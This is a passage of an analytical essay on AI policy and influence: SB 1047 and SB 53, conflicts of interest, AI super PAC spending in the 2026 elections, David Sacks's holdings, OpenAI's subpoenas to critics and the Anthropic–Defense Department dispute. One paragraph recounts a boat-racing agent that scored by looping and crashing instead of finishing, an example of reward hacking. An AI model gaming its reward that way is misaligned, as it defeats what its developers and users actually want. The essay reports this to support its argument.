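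Share prices provide a little more evidence. Alexander reports that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average after the veto, the same as the NASDAQ index. The day before, prediction markets had given the bill a 33 per cent chance of becoming law, so the veto should have removed about a third of any gain or loss investors expected from the bill. If investors had expected it to protect Alphabet and Microsoft from competitors, their shares should have done worse than the market. The test is weak, because AI was only part of both companies' business and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares.

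Weakening capture fits the companies' positions better, since most of the large firms opposed a safety bill that then failed. Alexander suspects that Newsom was repaying donors. The investor Ron Conway, for example, had given $200,000 to the campaign against removing Newsom from office in 2021, and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. But Alexander offers no evidence that Newsom vetoed the bill as a favour, and safety advocates reject this kind of argument, which relies on a donation followed by a welcome decision, when critics use it against them.

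Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Altman's critics had feared the opposite, that a threshold would cover too many companies. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting.

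Wiener compared the dispute to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, but it did not divide the public neatly by party. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans. An earlier poll by opponents had used wording that made the bill sound far worse.

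### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The main conflict-of-interest charge concerned Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. The center's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047 with two other groups and helped draft it. In July 2024, Pirate Wires (2024) pointed out that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had just launched its first tools for AI safety and security. SB 1047 would have made large developers hire auditors. If those developers also bought testing software, Hendrycks might profit from a law he had helped write.

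Hendrycks replied that the audits would resemble an accounting firm's work, checking whether a company had done what it promised but not whether its tests were good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that an accounting firm would still need data, which a tool like Gray Swan's could collect. It also noted that Gray Swan's website called Hendrycks "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", while he described himself only as an adviser.

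Six days after the article appeared, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and remain as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in shares, then corrected himself. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down.

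Hendrycks had a conflict of interest while he held shares in Gray Swan. Pirate Wires had good reason to report it, but did not show that he had written the audit clause to suit his company. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the lobbying arm, said that it gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. The audit requirement also stayed in the bill after Hendrycks had agreed to sell his shares, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was meant to profit Gray Swan.

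SB 1047's ethics rule might not have covered such a case. It barred board members from holding an interest in a company the board regulated, and the board would not necessarily have regulated a firm that sells testing software to developers. A stronger rule would cover anyone who sells compliance services and require outside groups that draft a bill to disclose their staff's financial holdings.

### What SB 53 changed

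After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy for frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Wiener based SB 53 partly on the group's June 2025 report.

The final law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two levels of duty. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. With each new model, a frontier developer must publish a short report on basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

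A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must also publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a model. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

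SB 53 doesn't ban unreasonably risky releases or require outside audits. It also doesn't set a standard that a framework must meet, so a company can comply by following a framework that promises little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only large developers can incur it.

An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the changes that Wiener and his colleagues made "to address opposition concerns". They removed whistleblower protection for contractors, the attorney general's power to change who was covered, and independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

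This is better evidence of weakening than the documents on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, because the committee explains why the text changed. Some of the changes may not have harmed the public. A higher revenue threshold, for example, protects young companies. But dropping the audits went against the advice of the governor's own experts, who had stressed the value of independent evaluation.

Some of the opposition came from trade groups that represent large technology companies. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to SB 53's exemption for small developers. They wrote that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size" and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. Newsom's experts had also warned against thresholds based on a company's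 size. Alexander had doubted that anyone really held the view Newsom gave for his veto, but the trade groups said they had held it since SB 1047.

If legislators had followed this advice, the full duties would have applied to start-ups too. The bill's opponents therefore made the proposal that would have done most to raise a barrier to entry. They may have made it mainly to resist the bill, since the same letter asked for lower penalties and more time to correct violations.

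OpenAI also wrote to Newsom in August 2025. According to AI News, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged him to avoid rules that might drive AI start-ups out of California but did not mention SB 53 by name. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53 and AI policy generally". Under the bill, start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue would have had few duties, and most would have had none.

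### Anthropic's support for SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The Decoder describes Anthropic as the only major AI company to endorse the bill openly. Anthropic wanted a federal law, but argued that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Congress. The company preferred SB 53's disclosure requirements to SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates".

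Anthropic also acknowledged that it and several competitors already did what the bill would require. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had described such requirements as a way for a large company to burden its rivals at little expense to itself. The burden here was small, though. Anthropic said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices, and the law lets a developer use the technical document it already publishes with a model as its transparency report.

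Anthropic supported SB 53 with the usual argument for binding every competitor, that companies might otherwise cut back their safety work and disclose less. It also wanted the bill to require more detail about safety tests and let regulators update the rules. More detailed disclosure would have raised Anthropic's own costs as well as its rivals', but regulators could later have updated the rules in ways that hurt smaller firms.

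### The exchange between Clark and Sacks

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Clark (2025) published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light. The child finds a pile of clothes, but humanity finds real creatures, by which he meant AI systems that nobody fully understands. He said his argument didn't depend on whether they were conscious.

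Clark gave several reasons for being "deeply afraid". Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed many more signs of recognising its own situation. AI tools had begun to write useful parts of the code for their successors. He also recalled an experiment he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016, in which an AI system learned to play a boat-racing game. It scored more points by circling through the same targets, crashing and catching fire along the way, than it could by finishing the race. Clark thought modern models had the same basic problem, because developers reward them for something that only roughly matches what people want.

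His policy proposals were mild and did not include licences or limits on competitors. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public, and he wanted the public to force them to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He said he wanted transparency rules in place before a public crisis, but a suspicious reader might point to his remark that such a crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

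David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and a venture capitalist with technology investments of his own, responded on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

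Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect start-ups. He also noted that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

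The exemption is a strong answer, because a company trying to keep out new rivals would be unlikely to ask the legislature to exempt them. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic earns revenue from start-ups that build products on its model, Claude, but not from those that train a rival model or use a free one. It could want its customers to do well and still want the other start-ups to fail.

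Sacks was also wrong about who was responsible for the California bills. Nonprofits sponsored both, and Anthropic held back its support for SB 1047 until late in the process. Anthropic did help keep state regulation possible by opposing a federal proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, but one company's lobbying can't explain the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the proposal.

Sacks would have a better argument if he pointed to the movement of staff between government and industry. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar, a leader of Newsom's expert group, will join it as chief global affairs officer. The move deserves scrutiny because the prospect of a job can influence advice. But on the clause that mattered most to start-ups, the group had advised against the kind of exemption that Anthropic proposed.

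Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, when Anthropic was proposing stronger federal rules. According to Fortune (2026), he claimed that Anthropic was using fear to obtain regulation that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. SB 53 doesn't fit that description, because Anthropic's largest competitors have similar safety practices and the law's full duties don't apply to start-ups. His claim is more plausible as a forecast that a mild law will lead to a harsher one.

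### The cost of compliance for a small and a large firm

The usual economic argument for entry-barrier capture is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs lawyers, engineers and managers for a safety framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose, for illustration, that SB 53's full duties cost $5 million a year and the short report and other basic duties cost $100,000.

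| Firm | Annual revenue | Cost if everyone had the full duties | Cost under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that has not trained a frontier model | $20 million | 25% of revenue | Nothing |
| Frontier developer below the revenue threshold | $400 million | 1.25% | 0.025% |
| Frontier developer just above the threshold | $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Frontier developer with very large revenue | $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

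Without thresholds, the start-up would pay a share of its revenue a thousand times larger than the largest developer's. That could easily put it out of business, and a critic who predicted entry-barrier capture would be right about the effect, whatever the motive. With the thresholds, the start-up pays nothing. Among companies that have the full duties, smaller ones are still at a disadvantage, since a developer with $600 million in revenue pays 33 times as large a share as one with $20 billion. But the smaller developer's share is 0.83 per cent of revenue, which is unlikely to decide whether it can compete at the frontier, where training a single model may cost over $100 million.

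SB 1047 would have treated some new companies differently because its threshold depended on spending. If the start-up with $20 million in revenue had raised enough from investors to spend $120 million on training a large model, SB 1047 would have covered it. A $5 million compliance bill would then have equalled a quarter of its revenue but only about 4 per cent of its training cost. Under SB 53 the same company would have only the basic duties. That is better for competition, but it also lets a laboratory with billions from investors and no product build a dangerous model without publishing a safety framework.

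The example also shows how weak SB 53's penalty is. A $1 million fine is a fifth of the assumed annual cost of compliance and 0.005 per cent of the largest developer's revenue. A company that cared only about money might prefer paying an occasional fine to complying, although it could face several fines at once and would risk its reputation.

### Growth, open models and later amendments

Thresholds protect a company only while it stays below them, and AI companies can grow quickly. Amodei reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. A company growing at that rate would go from $300 million to $500 million in less than three months. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the full duties start only in the year after a company passes the threshold. A start-up can also come under the full duties when another company buys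 it, because the law counts the revenue of companies that control it.

Open models are a harder problem. Fei-Fei Li argued in 2024 that SB 1047's shutdown requirement would effectively destroy the open-source AI community. In the bill's final text, the requirement applied only to copies the developer still controlled. Alexander also points out that Li had founded an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz and did not mention it in her article, but this doesn't affect whether her argument was right.

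A different part of SB 1047 gave open-source developers better grounds for concern. The bill would have required a company to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified copies of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer loses control of a model's weights once it releases them, so it might have decided not to release them. A start-up that relied on free models could then have lost its supplier, even though the bill imposed no duty on the start-up.

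SB 53 is much easier on open models than SB 1047 because it requires developers to publish information and does not forbid risky releases. The trade groups still wanted it to state explicitly that developers are not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially changed. The law's computing threshold counts both the original training and any later adaptation, which might worry a start-up that adapts a very large open model. However, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, so the start-up would probably not be covered.

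A legislature can also lower a threshold later. In SB 53, California's legislature found that smaller companies' models may one day pose serious catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be needed. The trade groups want the law to depend on a model's risk, and Anthropic has warned that the compute threshold may miss some powerful models. Other states can add duties. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Complying with two sets of rules raises a company's fixed costs, which is one reason many companies want a federal law to replace the state laws.

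For now, only California's legislature can change who must comply with SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, after hearing from academics, companies and open-source developers. Requiring legislation makes it harder for an agency to extend the law to start-ups, but it also slows the state's response if a small company builds a dangerous model. SB 1047's arrangement was a reasonable compromise, because an agency could have adjusted the compute threshold as technology changed while the minimum training cost stayed in the statute. It would still not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train, unless the legislature acted in time.

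## Campaign money and officials' investments, 2025 to 2026

Congress could override state AI laws such as California's SB 53 with a federal law, a step called preemption. President Trump and many technology investors have wanted such a law since 2025, arguing that companies can't follow a different set of rules in every state. Opponents reply that preemption without a federal safety standard would replace the state laws with nothing. AI executives and companies have funded both sides, and critics have accused people on each side of corruption.

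### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's budget bill, with no federal safety standard to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment, proposed by Marsha Blackburn, that removed the ban. Blackburn had asked about royalties for musicians at the 2023 hearing on AI, and her state, Tennessee, had recently passed a law to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices. Tabarrok had warned that organised interests like the music business would distort AI policy, but in this case such an interest helped to keep state safety laws possible.

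That autumn Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to attach an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. MacKenzie, in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, objected that neither chamber's version of the bill had contained one and that Scalise had published no text. MacKenzie's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI regulation. Scalise gave up in December. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this a significant loss for Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, and listed state lawmakers, attorneys general and prominent figures in Trump's movement among the opponents.

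Trump then announced an executive order, as Courier Newsroom reported, and signed it on 11 December 2025. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. He also told Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a bill for Congress that would override those laws. The White House published its framework for the bill in March 2026.

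Congress has not passed the Great American AI Act, the most developed federal AI bill, which comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Like California's SB 53, it would require large frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but it would also block state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrides state law so broadly.

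Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that no AI safety bill had enough support to pass. Proposals included a testing programme at the Energy Department and a requirement that powerful models have a "kill switch". Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that a federal standard could follow. However, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that it would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. State laws therefore remain the main American rules on frontier AI.

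### Who pays for the two networks

Most of the election money has gone through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, with about $100 million. It advocates light regulation and national rules that override state laws.

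*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists the network's main donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had opposed SB 1047, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors, as is the investor Joe Lonsdale, according to *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (Axios, 2026). The Brockmans gave their own money, so news stories that call the network "OpenAI's" are not quite accurate. Brockman was already one of the biggest donors to the campaign for light rules when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Anthropic's chief executive in September 2026 in saying that advanced models needed regulation and independent tests (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

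Public First, a smaller network that wants stronger safeguards, formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. One of its leaders, Brad Carson, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First has three super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily.

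*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million, and that the company barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. This condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertisements but has a limited effect on the group's total campaign spending, because a group that receives $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining income on campaigns.

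### How much they raised and spent

The available totals measure different things. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. In August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) gave a lower figure for all AI-focused committees, $107 million, from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. Leading the Future's total may include pledges or money held by its nonprofit, neither of which would appear in the committees' filings.

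By the November election, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. That total includes both sides of the dispute, and it is more than the five largest technology companies spent on all their federal lobbying in 2022. It excludes money for state campaigns, such as the $1.2 million that a Meta-backed committee spent on Texas primaries, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). It also excludes direct donations to candidates. Citation Needed reports that AI companies and executives gave $146,751 to Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican who lost his House seat.

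AI super PACs did most of their spending in the primaries, where Sledge counted $50.7 million from the two networks. They became much more cautious after June. Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June, after moving $20 million to its Democratic and Republican affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

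### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

More than two-fifths of the primary money, $21.3 million, went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him. Stan puts Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total for all super PACs that favour AI safety at $19 million.

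Bores, a prominent author of AI regulation, lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June. The loss is poor evidence that Leading the Future's spending against him decided the race. Bores's supporters spent about twice as much as his opponents in the AI industry. Lasher was also the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. Other legislators may still have concluded that writing AI regulation is dangerous.

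Leading the Future also gained little in policy. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. If so, the campaign against Bores may have helped the AI safety agenda he ran on.

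### The other primaries and the November election

Most of the candidates each network supported won their primaries. CNBC found that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, two had yet to face voters and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost. Public First supported candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Some of its wins were narrow. It spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, who led by little more than 1,000 votes on election night. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the AI and cryptocurrency industries had spent heavily in Illinois's Democratic primaries and often lost.

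AI super PACs did worse in November. Their largest spending in a competitive general election was $4.8 million, which two committees linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. But most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost, so Public First's own Republicans did badly too.

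The technology industry's combined election record looks even worse. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side supported by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of this was cryptocurrency money, including $64 million in a single Senate race in Ohio, so the figures are weak evidence of how AI super PACs in particular performed.

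### What the results show about the effect of money

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who would have won without it. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose methods the AI networks copied, claimed success in about 92 per cent of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted those races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future's 25 primary wins need the same scrutiny, because most of its candidates were incumbents, who rarely lose.

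The defeats in November don't prove that AI money repels voters either. Democrats gained seats across the country in an election about the cost of living, corruption and Trump. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to the AI industry. To learn whether those records lost them votes, we would need to know what share of the Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts had such records. Voters angry about a local data centre's noise and their higher electricity bills may also have no opinion on whether AI companies should publish their safety tests.

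Election results also don't measure the spending's most likely influence, which is on other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians". A legislator who sees $8 million of advertisements against Bores might decide not to write a similar bill, even if the advertisements changed no votes. Public First sends the opposite signal, that it will defend people who regulate AI.

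Stigler's theory gives some reason to take this seriously, because politicians have the most freedom to please donors on issues that few voters follow closely. In a survey by Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune that the money would "certainly" affect how members of Congress vote.

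Jorgensen may be right, but nobody has yet shown such an effect. A good test would compare members' votes on AI before and after a network supported them with the votes of similar members it ignored. It would also have to count bills that members dropped or never introduced. The new Congress will provide the first useful votes. The override that Leading the Future wants has failed twice so far, once before the network existed and once before it had spent anything in a congressional primary. The federal standard that Public First wants has not passed either.

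Neither side's critics have direct evidence of corruption in the strict sense, such as proof that a legislator promised a vote for a donation. The filings show lawful spending by people with a strong financial interest in the result. Leading the Future wants lighter rules for an industry in which its donors have invested, which fits weakening capture. Anthropic's gift supported a campaign to preserve state laws. Its rivals suspect it of seeking a barrier to entry, but the two leading state laws, in California and New York, place their main duties on large developers such as Anthropic.

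### David Sacks's investments

The complaint against Sacks is more serious in one respect because he held public office. Trump appointed him in December 2024 as a special government employee, a temporary official who may work up to 130 days a year for the government and keep an outside job. He remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, and became one of the main advocates of overriding state AI laws. He also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

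In late November 2025 the *New York Times* published an investigation into David Sacks's holdings. It concluded that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his work in Washington, according to Fortune (2025). The investigation found that Sacks had kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help directly or indirectly, according to *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, a statement by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen calling on him to resign.

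US law makes it a crime for officials to take part in particular government matters that affect their own finances. An official's employer can waive this ban if it decides that the financial interest is too small to affect the official's work. The White House gave Sacks one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. In a letter to the federal ethics office, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee quoted the cryptocurrency waiver, in which the White House acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments.

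Sacks sold some holdings, including shares in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Even so, Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public (2025) that "these are sham ethics waivers" because they lacked a rigorous and objective analysis. In a September 2025 letter, Senator Warren's office asked how many days he had served. Sacks had said he wanted to spend half his time in Washington, which is about 130 days in a normal working year, so he had almost no margin under the limit.

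Sacks denied the accusation. His spokeswoman told the *Times* that he had followed the ethics rules and that his government work had cost him money. Several technology leaders, including Altman, defended him.

The number of stakes somewhat overstates the problem, because a company can have "ties to AI" just by adding a chatbot to its software. A policy that helps the whole industry might change the value of each stake very little. SB 53, for example, imposes almost nothing on the kind of start-up Craft Ventures usually invests in, so Sacks had little to gain from overriding that law alone. But the override he supported was far broader and would also have blocked state rules on how companies use AI in hiring, insurance or health care, and those rules can apply to small firms.

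The *Times* investigation did not prove that Sacks chose a policy to enrich himself. Many Republicans and investors without his job held the same views, and it would be inconsistent to treat a shared opinion as proof against Sacks but not against Dustin Moskovitz's grantees. But Moskovitz was a private citizen who had to persuade officials, while Sacks could advise the president directly and help write an executive order. The public was entitled to more assurance from Sacks than a waiver from his own employer.

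Sacks left the post in March 2026 but still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' links to industry.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI was also accused in 2025 of using the courts to intimidate people who wanted regulation. Elon Musk was suing to stop the company from becoming a more conventional business. As part of its defence, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

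Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI sought private messages with California legislators, students and its own former employees. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 at the time, and Calvin believed OpenAI was using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to frighten its critics.

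Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. He said it was reasonable to ask whether Musk had funded or coordinated the groups opposing the restructuring, and that subpoenas are normal in litigation. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

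Kwon's explanation accounts for a question about Musk's money, but not for the demand for Encode's correspondence about SB 53, a bill that had no bearing on how OpenAI was organised. Whatever OpenAI intended, such a demand costs a large company little and can take up weeks of a small nonprofit's time. It could therefore discourage criticism and so weaken safety rules, though it is not corruption in the strict sense, because OpenAI used a lawful procedure and held no public office.

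OpenAI and its critics agree that the public should know who pays for political campaigns. A general disclosure law would serve that purpose better than subpoenas, because it would apply to OpenAI's allies as well as its opponents and would reveal donors without making private messages to legislators public.

### Does money on both sides favour doing nothing?

Every available option on federal AI law, including passing none, has wealthy backers, so a legislator can't choose between them by checking which has money behind it. Without a federal law, California and New York keep their rules, which Public First's supporters prefer to a weak federal standard. If Congress overrides state rules and does nothing else, Leading the Future's donors get most of what they paid for. A sceptic could argue that Congress should pass no AI law because any law will now serve whichever donors spent more, but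 that would also be choosing an outcome some donors want.

The two sides' donations don't simply cancel out. White told WYSU that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". People connected to those companies could disagree about frontier safety while both ignored other concerns, such as workers who might lose their jobs. Legislators who heard only from the two networks would then have a narrow view of what AI policy is for. That is a good reason for them to find other advisers, but it doesn't justify leaving frontier models unregulated.

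Specific rules could reduce the influence of money whichever policy wins.

Disclosure is the easiest reform to defend. Super PACs must already name their donors, which is how reporters learned about Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Voters can use this information. Lasher could dismiss two AI companies in his victory speech because their role was common knowledge. But nonprofits like Public First Action generally don't have to name their donors, and the public knew of Anthropic's $20 million because Anthropic chose to announce it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting, says that Leading the Future has also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog has alleged that this breaks disclosure rules. Congress could require every group that spends on elections to report the original source of large gifts and the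 final recipient of large payments.

Recusal, in which officials stay out of decisions that affect their own investments, works well for someone with a few shares. It would not have worked for Sacks, because an AI adviser with hundreds of AI investments would have to recuse himself from his whole job. Such a person should sell the holdings or decline the post. Where a waiver is unavoidable, the federal ethics office could make the final decision, and the White House could publish its reasons for the waiver before the official starts work.

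Limits on spending would address the problem most directly but are the hardest to obtain. Court decisions in 2010, beginning with the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling, let groups that act independently of candidates spend unlimited amounts. Congress can't cap that spending unless the courts change their view or the country amends its constitution. Congress can tighten the rules on coordination with candidates, but the Federal Election Commission needs four votes to enforce them, and neither party may hold more than three of its six seats.

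None of these measures has to come before a safety law. Legislators can also write the safety law so that donors have less to gain from it later, for example by fixing thresholds in the statute, as SB 1047 did with its minimum training cost. They could make an override of state laws take effect only once federal duties apply, so that a company can't get the state laws removed and then spend years delaying their replacement. The three-year limit in Obernolte and Trahan's bill also helps, because if the federal rules turned out to be weak, states could act again without persuading Congress to repeal anything.

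## The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

Opponents of AI regulation often fear that officials would use safety powers to punish their critics and favour their friends. This differs from regulatory capture because politicians, rather than an industry, would be abusing the system. The best test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow some lawful military uses of its model, Claude. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor.

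### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could choose and attack targets by itself.

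In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put such a term into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

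On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept and said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade the military's contractors and suppliers to do any business with Anthropic. On its face, the order barred a company that sold boots to the army from buying Claude for its accountants. The Department completed the paperwork in a few days. It relied on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, had written after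 the announcement.

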